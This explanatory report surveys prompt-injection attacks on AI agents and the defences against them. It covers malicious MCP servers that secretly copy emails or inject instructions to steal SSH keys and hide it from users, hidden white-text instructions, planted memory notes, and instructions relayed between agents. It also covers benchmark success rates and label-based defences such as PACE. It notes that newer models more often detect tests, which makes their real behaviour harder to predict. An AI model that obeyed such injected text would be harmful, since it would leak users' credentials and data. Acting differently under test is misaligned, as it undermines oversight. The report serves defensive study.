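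iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* quotes ActiveCampaign, the company behind Postmark, which said the package was an impostor that had "built trust over 15 versions". Building that trust did not take long. By iTnews' dates, the first version appeared on 15 September and the harmful one two days later. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker, but download counts are a rough guide to how many people use a package.

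The agent wrote an ordinary email and the server's code added a hidden recipient, so no prompt injection was involved. If the support firm had used the package, its record of the tool call would have shown only the recipient that the agent chose. The extra copy would have appeared in the email service's log, where the Postmark team told users to look.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 that did use injected instructions. A server called productivity-suite offered to format and summarise text, and for the first three tool calls it did just that. It then changed the tool descriptions and prompt templates it sent to the client, adding instructions to find SSH keys, cloud credentials and similar files and to hide this from the user. Because of the delay, a short security test would cover only the harmless version.

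Fogel, who works for Pillar Security, traced the campaign to one GitHub account. In 74 minutes on 10 August, the account proposed changes to 23 software projects. Seventeen proposals would have added the remote server to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden file on the user's own computer, and two were submissions to directories. When Fogel checked, no project had merged the changes through GitHub's normal process. The campaign shows that someone tried this attack on real projects, but not that it worked.

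Deadbugz relied on the agent because a remote server can't read a user's files. A hostile server running on the user's own computer could usually read and take them directly, without giving the model any instructions. Bishop Fox built a scanner that lists the passwords and keys a local server can reach, and it found SSH keys and cloud credentials planted for the demonstration.

The two cases also call for different checks. Bishop Fox notes that users who stayed on an earlier version of postmark-mcp were safe. Comparing tool descriptions would probably not have protected those who updated, because the harmful change was in the code that sent the email. Staying on one version would not have stopped Deadbugz, because its code already contained the delayed instructions and most of its proposals pointed to a remote server that its owner could alter at any time. Deadbugz's tool descriptions did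 change, however, and Fogel recommends that clients store a fingerprint of a server's descriptions when the user approves it, then ask for approval again if the descriptions no longer match.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The announcement of the revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents it mainly as a way to make servers more reliable and easier to run at scale. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) appeared the same day and said support was coming to all Claude products. Several of the revision's changes also affect injected instructions.

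One is a limit on when a server can make requests. Under the old rules, a server could contact the client unprompted, for instance to have the client's model generate text, a feature known as sampling. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a server now has to wait for a call and put any request in its reply. The security company Akamai credits the revision with ending unsolicited prompts from servers. Sampling is being phased out but will keep working for at least a year. A hostile server can still put any text in a reply or a tool description.

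The revision also tightened the rules for tool lists. A server's list may change over time, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests. Deadbugz's tool descriptions changed after three tool calls, which the rule forbids. An attacker can ignore the rule, but operators can test for violations. A client that has made several calls could fetch the list again while a second machine, using the same credentials, fetches it for the first time. A compliant server should give both the same list. Matching lists don't prove compliance, though, because a server that counted calls by credential would give the altered list to both.

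An exception to the rule lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions, since there's no point in offering a tool the caller can't use. A reviewer with a test account may therefore see a different list from the one the live agent receives.

Each list now also comes with a period during which the client can reuse it. A client that keeps a list it has already checked won't pick up a poisoned replacement until it fetches the list again. But the server chooses the period, and the specification's page on tools doesn't require the client to ask for approval again when the list changes.

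Finally, the revision removed sessions, which had let a server keep track of a client between calls. A server that needs to keep track of something now returns a handle, such as the reference number of a shopping basket, and the model includes it in later calls. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) warns that an injected instruction could plant or expose a handle, which would then work like a credential.

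How serious this is depends on whether the server authenticates its callers. For servers that do, the specification recommends treating a handle only as a name and checking on every call that the caller may use it. A stolen handle would then be useless to an outsider. On a server without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it, so Kale's warning applies in full.

None of the listed changes adds a record of who wrote the text in a tool result, so a note that an outsider put in the manual still reaches the support agent as it did before July.

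### Warnings that a server attaches to its own tools

MCP lets a server describe its tools' behaviour through optional annotations, or hints. One marks a tool as read-only, and another shows whether it interacts with the outside world. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post on these annotations, advises treating anything that a tool treats as external as a possible source of untrusted content. If a server gives no hints, the default assumption is that the tool can make destructive changes and reach outside parties. Clients vary in how strictly they apply those defaults.

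According to the post, a hostile server can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete files, so the specification requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. Most clients treat any installed server as trusted. Hints are therefore most useful when the server's owner is honest but the server passes on other people's text, as in the support example.

Google's Chrome team gives similar advice for WebMCP, a way for websites to offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. An agent can open a page and encounter new tool descriptions that its operator has never reviewed, possibly while the user is logged in to the site. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports that the guidance describes two main dangers. The first is a malicious manifest, which hides instructions in the names, descriptions or parameters of a site's tools.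 The second is a contaminated output, a tool result that contains instructions. Even a trusted tool can return one if its results include reviews, comments or forum posts.

Chrome's guidance assumes that some injected instructions will get through, and says that no model can guarantee safety by itself. It recommends asking the user to confirm actions beforehand and setting fixed rules, such as limits on the length of tool responses and on which sites can interact. Classifiers can also scan tool descriptions and outputs. A length limit on its own would do little to stop a short instruction, and Zhang and colleagues count it as only partial sanitisation.

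For contaminated outputs, Chrome suggests that developers add a label called untrustedContentHint to any tool that returns text from users or other outside sources. The documentation server's owner could put an equivalent label on the tool that searches the manual, but it would cover the official pages as well as the users' notes. The server would have to label each passage in its reply to distinguish the two. In March, the agenda of the group working on MCP's annotations included whether to allow annotations on tool responses.

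## Will the model obey the instruction when it arrives?

A server can label a manual page as containing text written by strangers, but the support agent's model may still follow an instruction on that page. Whether it does depends on how the developer trained the model and how the operator's software presents the text.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to respect an order of authority, often called an instruction hierarchy. The developer's rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's requests. Text that arrives through tools, such as web pages and emails, comes last.

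In the training examples, instructions from these sources conflict. For instance, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole mailbox. Training rewards the model for summarising the email and penalises it for forwarding the mailbox, so it becomes more likely to handle similar conflicts the same way.

Google generates many of its examples automatically. SecurityWeek describes a continuous cycle in which an automated attacker writes injected instructions that target sensitive information, and Google trains Gemini to ignore them and do what the user asked. OpenAI also has an automated attacker, a model called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other.

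The ranking depends on how a text arrives, not on who wrote it. In the support example, the outsider's comment and the software maker's official fix both arrive as search results. A model that ignored every instruction in a search result couldn't apply the official fix, so the model has to judge whether each step serves the user's request. An attacker can write an instruction that appears to serve that request, as Noma did with its list of questions in ForcedLeak.

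### Marking outside text as data

Applications can support this training by marking outside text. The operator's software might put a marker before and after each search result, or insert a special character throughout it. In the standing instructions, the operator then tells the model to use marked text for information and not to follow any instructions in it. Google lists a related defence for Gemini, "security thought reinforcement", which surrounds the content with reminders to stick to the user's task.

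If a provider returns search results in encrypted form, only the provider can mark them.

Neither method guarantees that the model will ignore an injected instruction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training and marking make the tokens of a harmful tool call less likely but not impossible. The training examples also cover only the attacks that developers devised or their automated attackers generated. After training Gemini this way, Google DeepMind (2025) said that no model is completely immune. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* says that prompt injection "cannot be solved by system prompts alone" and describes further checks outside the model.

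### 28 models in October 2025

A year ago, models already differed widely in whether they obeyed injected instructions. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models in an agent that could fetch web pages and search a company's internal documents, which included a secret about a fictional Project Alpha. A user asked the agent to summarize a blog post that contained an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to look up the secret and send it to the researchers' server in a web request.

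The researchers tested each model with 89 attack templates in 12 variations each, or 1,068 attempts per model. The attacks never worked on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, but they worked on Grok 4 in 72.4 percent of attempts. Half of the models had attack success rates of 1.4 percent or less. Larger models were not consistently safer. Disguising the instruction, for example by encoding it or translating it into Hindi, lowered the success rate overall, because a heavily altered instruction is harder for the model to follow.

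Rall and colleagues credit OpenAI's low rates to its instruction hierarchy, whose training data include conflicts in tool calls. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which fits that explanation, but the study didn't compare versions of a model with and without the training. Some of the models were small, so a rate of zero may also mean that the model couldn't carry out the instruction, which required finding the secret, building a web address and requesting it.

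The study tested a weak attacker, because the researchers tried each attack once and didn't revise the ones that failed. But they also made the attacker's task easier by sending the agent straight to the hostile page, so the attack didn't depend on a search engine. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and the results are now mainly useful as history.

### Twelve assistants and a hidden line

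Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a smaller test, run in June 2026 on live consumer AI assistants. The testers invented a brand of earbuds and published a fake review page. They placed text far off the screen telling any AI assistant to call the earbuds the best available and to end its reply with a verification tag. They then gave each of the twelve assistants a link to a separate copy of the page and asked what a buyer should know.

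Each copy of the page had a secret address and a unique tag, so the server log showed which assistants had fetched it, and a tag in an answer proved that the hidden text had reached the assistant. Nine assistants fetched the page. Mistral's obeyed the hidden instruction and included the tag in its answer. Claude, Grok and Kimi pointed out the instruction, and Claude and Kimi also warned the user not to trust the page.

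The headline result is that one in twelve assistants obeyed the instruction, but one in nine is fairer, since ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI never fetched the page. Neither figure is a reliable success rate, because eleven of the assistants were tested only once, and an assistant that obeyed such instructions half the time would have had an even chance of passing. The instruction was also deliberately obvious, and obeying it produced only a false sentence, as in the trials with instructions from real web pages.

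The page also contained a visible, unsupported claim that the battery failed after three months. Four of the eight assistants that answered from the page repeated this as fact, including three that had not obeyed the hidden instruction.

### Rates for recent models

Developers publish injection test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Several use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Gemini rates in the table come from Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Anthropic's results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*, except the coding result, which Digital Applied (2026) takes from the Fable 5 system card. The OpenAI rate is from TechRepublic. The Claude and GPT models in the table are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which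 came out in November 2026, so the rates are only a rough guide to those two newer models.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | Not given | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | Not given | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | 2.8% |
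| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, model alone | Not given | Not given | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, with added safeguards | Not given; 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Content read through tools | Average over attempts | Automated attacker | 3.77% |

Readers can't use these rates to rank the three companies' models. Even the Gray Swan results for Gemini and Claude may not be comparable, since Claude's rate is for attackers who had 15 attempts and Gemini's could be for any number. The coding result of 0.41 percent may be the share of attempts that succeeded, in which case the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded could be much higher.

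Comparing models within one test is safer than comparing them across tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 5.5 percent after 15 attempts, and its successor, Opus 5, had a rate of 2.0 percent. The most capable model in a family isn't always the most resistant. In the browser test without added safeguards, Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.93 percent, about a quarter of Opus 5's. In OpenAI's tests, Luna, the fastest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had a rate of 2.94 percent, lower than that of the flagship, Sol.

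The zero for Opus 5 was measured with Anthropic's software, which scanned incoming text for instructions before the model read it and separately blocked dangerous actions. A firm that builds its own agent on the same model may not have those safeguards. The true success rate could also be above zero, since the test covered only 129 scenarios. If the rate were 2.3 percent, 129 independent trials would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

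OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99 percent robustness to direct injection and 97.13 percent to indirect injection. If robustness means the share of attacks that failed, about 2.9 percent of the indirect attacks succeeded.

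The next version of a model may not keep these gains. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it had seen regressions in resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted the models' refusals in response. Jailbreaks are a different attack, but the regressions show that safety properties can get worse between releases. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved in Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2.

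Newer models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports much higher awareness in Google's model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, attacks would succeed less often in the laboratory than in use. It is unclear how much this affects injection tests.

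### How a low rate adds up

Suppose the support agent's model obeys the outsider's comment in 0.5 percent of the cases in which it reads it. If each case is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt. With $p = 0.005$ and $n = 100$, the chance that all the attempts fail is $0.995^{100}$, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one success is about 39 percent. After 500 attempts it is about 92 percent.

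The outsider doesn't have to do anything more to get those attempts, because one comment counts as a new attempt each time a customer's query brings it into the context. At the 0.14 exposure rate from the original example, 100 attempts would take about 714 queries.

But real attempts aren't independent, and measured rates usually climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results from November 2025 for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results from February 2026 for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards.

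| Test | Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

If attempts on Opus 4.6 had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6 percent by the eighth attempt.

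One likely reason for the gap is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If the comment works 5 percent of the time on one type of query, which makes up a tenth of the total, and never works on the rest, the average is still 0.5 percent per attempt. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a single, randomly chosen type of query has only about a 10 percent chance of success, because there is a 90 percent chance that the comment never works on that type. Repeating the same text also tends to produce the same response, so an attempt that fails once will probably fail again.

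An attacker who learns from earlier attempts, by contrast, is more likely to succeed. If the attacker uses the first 50 attempts to find wording that works 5 percent of the time, and then makes 50 more with it, the chance of at least one success rises from 39 to about 94 percent. The actual chance can therefore be higher or lower than 39 percent.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks measures its resistance only to those attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker sees what failed and changes the next attempt, as a real attacker would. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is, so Google refines each attack in its tests based on the model's response.

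Letting attackers adapt to a defence can considerably change how effective it appears. When Google tested defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptation raised the attack success rate in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks, which helped. In a scenario involving email, SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, but the results show that a model can be much improved and still fail to resist an attack more than half the time.

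People can also adapt their attacks, as programs do. Dziemian (2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 participants tried more than 272,000 times to hijack agents running on 13 models without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model. With so many attempts, this is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attack would work, but it shows that none of the 13 models is immune.

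An outsider posting on a forum gets less feedback than these testers, because the firm's agent doesn't report back when it ignores a comment. But the outsider can pay for access to the same model, build a similar agent and practise on it. This practice would be less accurate because the outsider wouldn't know the firm's tool descriptions and standing instructions. An attacker who targets a widely used product such as Copilot can practise on the product itself.

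### Is the model resistant enough to rely on?

The developers have a reasonable case that their training makes models safe enough for some uses. Attack success rates have fallen in tests that stayed the same, including the coding test, where Digital Applied puts the rate at 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.41 percent for Fable 5. Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in Gray Swan's benchmark. Google DeepMind's stated goal was to make attacks harder and costlier, not impossible, and the training meets that goal. An agent that summarises public pages, or drafts replies for an employee to check, may already be safe enough, because a rare successful attack would do little damage.

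The support agent is a harder case because the firm could tolerate a few odd summaries a month, but not a few leaked ticket histories. Lowering the model's chance of obeying from the original 2 percent to 0.5 percent would cut the total from 14 to 3.5 successes per 10,000 queries. If the firm handled 10,000 such queries a month, the outsider would still receive three or four customers' ticket histories in that time.

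An operator also cannot tell from a system card whether 0.5 percent is the right figure for its own agent. OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use, as TechRepublic notes. Even for the same model, results vary with the tools it uses. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's June 2026 system card that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 for robustness with connectors, which are ready-made links to other services, but 0.910 with function calls, which operators usually use to add their own tools. In Anthropic's February tests, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

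PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* makes the same point about a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and PromptArmor says its attacks succeeded against Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but one success is enough to show that Carbon's perfect score elsewhere doesn't extend to every set of tools.

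The firm could test its own agent by planting harmless instructions in copies of its tickets and manuals. To be 95 percent confident that the agent obeys such instructions less than 0.5 percent of the time, the firm would need about 600 independent trials in which the agent never obeyed, and about 3,000 to get below 0.1 percent. Many firms could afford this. But the result would cover only the attacks the testers thought of, and few firms can match the automated attackers at Google or OpenAI. The firm would also have to repeat the trials whenever it added a tool or the provider changed the model.

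According to Penligent, another security vendor, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance advises operators to design the system so that an attack does limited harm even when the manipulation succeeds.

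## Can the operator track where text came from after it arrives?

If the firm can't rely on the model to ignore the outsider's comment, it can restrict what the agent does after reading it. To do that, the firm's software has to identify which text came from outsiders. The client can do this when a search result arrives, because it records which tool returned the result. It can label even a result that the search provider has encrypted, because the label doesn't depend on the contents. Tracking the text afterwards is harder, because agents constantly rewrite, save and pass on what they read.

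### How text loses its origin

When the firm's model summarizes the forum thread, it writes new text, so a search for the outsider's phrases may find nothing. The summary can still contain the outsider's request, as it did when ChatGPT's browsing model included Tenable's planted instruction in its summary.

An agent that saves an injected instruction to memory may act on it long after it arrived. Suppose the support agent closes the ticket and saves a note that the next time this error comes up, it should send the ticket history to a diagnostics address, which belongs to the outsider. A month later another customer reports the error, and the agent finds the advice in its own notes. By then the forum thread is no longer in the context, and the outsider may have deleted the comment. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats anything that comes from memory as untrusted, like a web page.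 This is safe but crude, because a customer's genuine preference for short replies gets the same label as the planted note.

Text can also arrive inside a file, such as an image. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the logo of an email signature. A scanner that reads only text misses them. When one of the agent's tools extracts the text from the image, the instructions appear as that tool's output, and a system that labels text only when it arrives may have no label for them.

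An agent can also hand text to another agent as a task. Suppose the firm uses a separate agent for outgoing mail. The support agent reads the comment, obeys it, and asks the mail agent to send the ticket history to the outside address. The mail agent has never read the forum thread and receives only a routine request from inside the firm.

### Instructions that cross between agents

In October 2026, press reports described demonstrations of this kind by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. The systems belonged to or had links with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital department and the US federal government. According to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an attacker could in each case get one agent inside a network to pass a malicious instruction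 to others. Utility agents, such as translators, often have weak filters or none, and the next agent follows the instruction because it treats the sender as trusted. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* adds that the receiving system might have rejected the same command if the attacker had sent it directly.

Mohiuddin calls the technique "protocol pivoting" and had described it in June in an Internet-Draft, a work in progress circulated among engineers who write internet standards. The draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), describes an attack that begins with an instruction in content that an agent reads. The agent uses MCP to call an internal service, then delegates a task to a second agent through a different protocol, such as Agent2Agent (A2A). The second agent inherits the trust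 given to the first and may then deal with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that this is just a form of prompt injection. He seems right about the cause, because a model is still mistaking an outsider's text for an instruction. But passing the text through another agent removes evidence that the model could have used. An agent that reads a forum page can tell that it is a forum page, whereas the mail agent has only the other agent's request. Chang and colleagues suspected that this kind of loss explained why a team of agents proved far easier to attack than a single agent on the same model.

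The published details of Mohiuddin's cases include little about the relay itself. The most detailed account concerns Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which would follow a web redirect to an internal address without checking it. An attacker who controlled part of the request could use the tool to contact services that are closed to outsiders. That flaw scored 8 out of 10 for severity, compared with only 2.7 for Rapid7's. Google's fix limits the addresses the tool may contact. This protects the internal services no matter who makes the request, but it gives the next agent no way to learn that a task began on a web page. Neither press report states how often receiving agents obeyed.

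*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) recommends that any layer joining two protocols carry identity, capability and provenance. The mail agent would then receive, along with the task, a record of who was asking, what that party was allowed to do, and where the request came from. This can work when one firm runs both agents, but it is much weaker when another company runs the receiving agent, because A2A is designed to let remote agents hide their internal state. *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that a client therefore can't verify what such an agent does with the data it receives. The client must also be unable to verify what the agent does with any labels attached to that data.

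### The label rule, step by step

The simplest labelling system has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and works in three steps.

1. When text enters the system, the software labels it according to its source.
2. When a tool or a model produces an output, the software labels the output untrusted if any of the inputs was untrusted.
3. When the agent requests a consequential action, the software checks the labels and blocks the call if untrusted text could have influenced it.

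If trusted counts as 0 and untrusted as 1, the second step is

$$\ell(\text{output}) = \max\big(\ell(x_1), \ell(x_2), \dots, \ell(x_n)\big)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the inputs. This is what keeps the origin attached to a summary, a saved note or a task for another agent. Since the software never interprets the text, the outsider can't get around the rule by rephrasing the instruction.

Deciding what counts as an input is the hard part. An ordinary program's inputs are clear, but the operator can't see which passages in the context led a model to write a particular sentence. Cautious software therefore counts the whole context as input, so a single web search makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. In the support example, the labels would be as follows.

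| Text | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request for help with the error | Customer, signed in to their account | Trusted, for that account only |
| Customer's registered email address | The firm's own database | Trusted |
| Forum thread, with the outsider's comment | Web search | Untrusted |
| Everything the model writes after the search | The model, with the thread in its context | Untrusted |

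The model might obey the comment and request an email that sends the ticket history to the outside address. The software would still block the request because it has an untrusted label.

Now suppose the model ignores the instruction and uses the correct fix from the same thread to write a helpful email to the customer's registered address, which is what the firm bought the agent to do. The software blocks that email too, because the model wrote it after reading the forum.

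The firm could check each part of the call separately. For email, it could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source but allow untrusted text in the body. The helpful reply would go out, and the theft would still fail because the outside address came from the forum. The software would still block some legitimate emails. For example, it would refuse if the customer asked for a copy to go to their accountant and the agent found the address on the accountant's website.

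Checking the parts separately can also miss some attacks. An outsider could write a comment telling the agent to send the ticket history to another customer, whose registered address is in the firm's database. The address is genuine and trusted, but the outsider chose it. To catch this, the software has to track what influenced the choice of address as well as where the address came from, which brings back the need to label the whole context.

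### Fixing the plan or carrying the labels: CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, handle this problem differently. CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. For the support agent, the plan might be to look up the ticket, search for the error, draft a reply from the results and send it to the registered address. The outsider's comment could affect the draft, but it couldn't add a step or change the recipient. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes how CaMeL works out the expected steps and data flows from the user's request, then enforces them using two models and checks on how each value may be used.

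The drawback is that the agent can't easily change course. If the forum thread shows that the fix depends on the customer's software version, and the plan has no step for looking that up, the agent is stuck. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a result in which CaMeL completed 0 percent of tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the next step often depends on what the agent has just found. They also object to the cost of CaMeL's repeated model calls.

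FIDES lets the agent decide its steps as it goes, and carries two kinds of label through them. An integrity label records whether text is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. The outsider's comment is public but untrustworthy, while a ticket history is trustworthy but private. A policy can therefore stop private data from going to an outside address, and can separately stop untrusted text from choosing the recipient. The agent could look up the software version after reading the thread, because a lookup does no harm. But it would face the same problem as before when sending the email, unless the firm had written a policy allowing that kind of reply. Sequeira and Iqbal consider the fixed set of labels too rigid, though they were promoting a competing system.

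### PACE: origin and authority together

Li and colleagues' system, PACE, intercepts each tool call just before it runs. It stores a frozen copy of the call so that nothing can change the details between checking the call and running it. It then makes two checks.

The path check uses a graph of everything that has flowed through the agent's run. It looks for a route from untrusted text, or from a secret, to a harmful effect. If it finds one, it proposes the least disruptive way to cut it, usually by blocking the call. PACE traces a value by comparing it with those it has already recorded. It recognises registered secrets in several standard encodings, but can miss them if the model has paraphrased, translated or split them up.

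The authority check converts the user's authenticated request into a list of permitted effects, with limits on purpose, resources, budget and time. Nothing the model writes can extend that list. For the support agent, the customer's request might permit one email to the registered address. The check would block an email to the outsider because nobody with authority had asked for it, and it could do so without tracing the idea back to a forum.

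Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models and compared it with other defences. The table gives some of their results for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each attack success rate is for the most successful group of attacks in that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Defence | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) | None | 100% | 73.8% |
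| | CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% |
| | PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | None | 19.5% | 74.8% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| | PACE | 0% | 73.6% |
| WASP (web tasks) | None | 4.8% | 86.9% |
| | FIDES | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| | PACE | 0% | 95.2% |

The figures for CaMeL and FIDES call for caution because the developers of a rival system produced them. Attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence. This odd result may have more to do with how FIDES was adapted to the benchmark than with its design. CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn matches the result Sequeira and Iqbal cite.

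In its own evaluation, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons across attack types and models, and tied for the lowest in another 14. It reduced task completion by at most 2.9 percentage points on the full benchmarks. But in one set of strengthened attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, 30.8 percent still succeeded, down from 50.5 percent without a defence.

The researchers also ran a small adaptive test, in which a program kept revising its attacks on 30 targets that the user's request didn't authorise. The program succeeded against 21 targets with no defence and none with PACE. Because the test had only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11 percent.

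To measure how much each check contributed, Li and colleagues switched parts of PACE on and off in 1,167 cases with a Qwen model. The full system, shown in the last row, also has a component that adapts or restores calls to avoid refusing too many.

| Active checks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
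| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone stopped the attacks in these two benchmarks, but it also stopped nearly all the legitimate work. On AgentDyn it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, or 88 percent. This is the same problem as the support agent's blocked email, and it is widespread because most useful tasks involve an agent reading something from outside and then acting. The authority check gave almost the same protection while blocking much less legitimate work. This is a reason for operators to start by defining what each request permits, and to use the text's origin as supporting evidence.

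The table also shows that PACE's effect on task completion depends on the tasks. In this selection of AgentDyn cases, full PACE halved the share of tasks completed, from 66.7 to 33.3 percent, although the loss on the full benchmarks was under three points. An operator can't assume that the smaller loss will apply to its own agent.

PACE achieved these results by relaxing its rules. The tested version can restore a call that fails the path check if the authority check approves it. Li and colleagues proved that a stricter version keeps untrusted text and secrets away from harmful effects along every route in the graph, but they note that the proof doesn't extend to restored calls.

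PACE also needs an accurate description of what each tool does, and refuses calls to tools that lack one. It can't check hidden effects in a third party's tool. The postmark-mcp package, which secretly copied emails to its creator, would have looked like an ordinary email tool with an authorised recipient.

### Agent-Sentry: learning what normal runs look like

It takes work to write permissions for every type of request, so Sequeira and Iqbal's system, Agent-Sentry, learns from earlier runs instead. For every action, it records where each input came from, such as the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted one, then applies up to three checks.

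- A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of their inputs with earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
- For ambiguous actions, a fixed lookup checks sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, against a list from past legitimate runs. It can approve an unfamiliar value if that value really does appear in a trusted source.
- A language model judges the actions that are still unresolved, by comparing them with the user's request and short extracts from the untrusted text.

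The classifier doesn't use the meaning of the retrieved text, so an attacker's persuasive wording can't affect its decisions. In tests on Sequeira and Iqbal's own benchmark, it made 96.1 percent of decisions alone, and only 3.1 percent reached the language model. The language model is the step most exposed to an attacker's wording. It checks for commands in text that should be descriptive, so a fake invoice in the normal format with the attacker's account number may well get through.

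Agent-Sentry adds fields to each tool in which the model must record the source of every value. This is a weak point, because a model under an attacker's influence could falsely record the user's request as the source. Agent-Sentry guards against this by searching earlier untrusted results for the same value, which works for a copied email address but less well for something the model has reworded.

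The researchers' benchmark contains 5,380 recorded runs, 2,081 of them with successful attacks. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8 percent of these attacks and allowed 96.4 percent of the legitimate runs. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, it blocked 94.3 percent of successful attacks and allowed about 95 percent of legitimate runs. All these runs were recorded, so the attackers could not adapt to the defence. The percentages for legitimate runs aren't comparable with PACE's, because Li and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent finished, which also reflects failures unrelated to security.

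The results were worse for agents that handle GitHub projects and shopping, where 6 to 8 percent of legitimate runs were blocked. Those agents often need details that appear only in outside text, such as a product listing. The support agent also relies on outside text when it looks for a fix on a forum.

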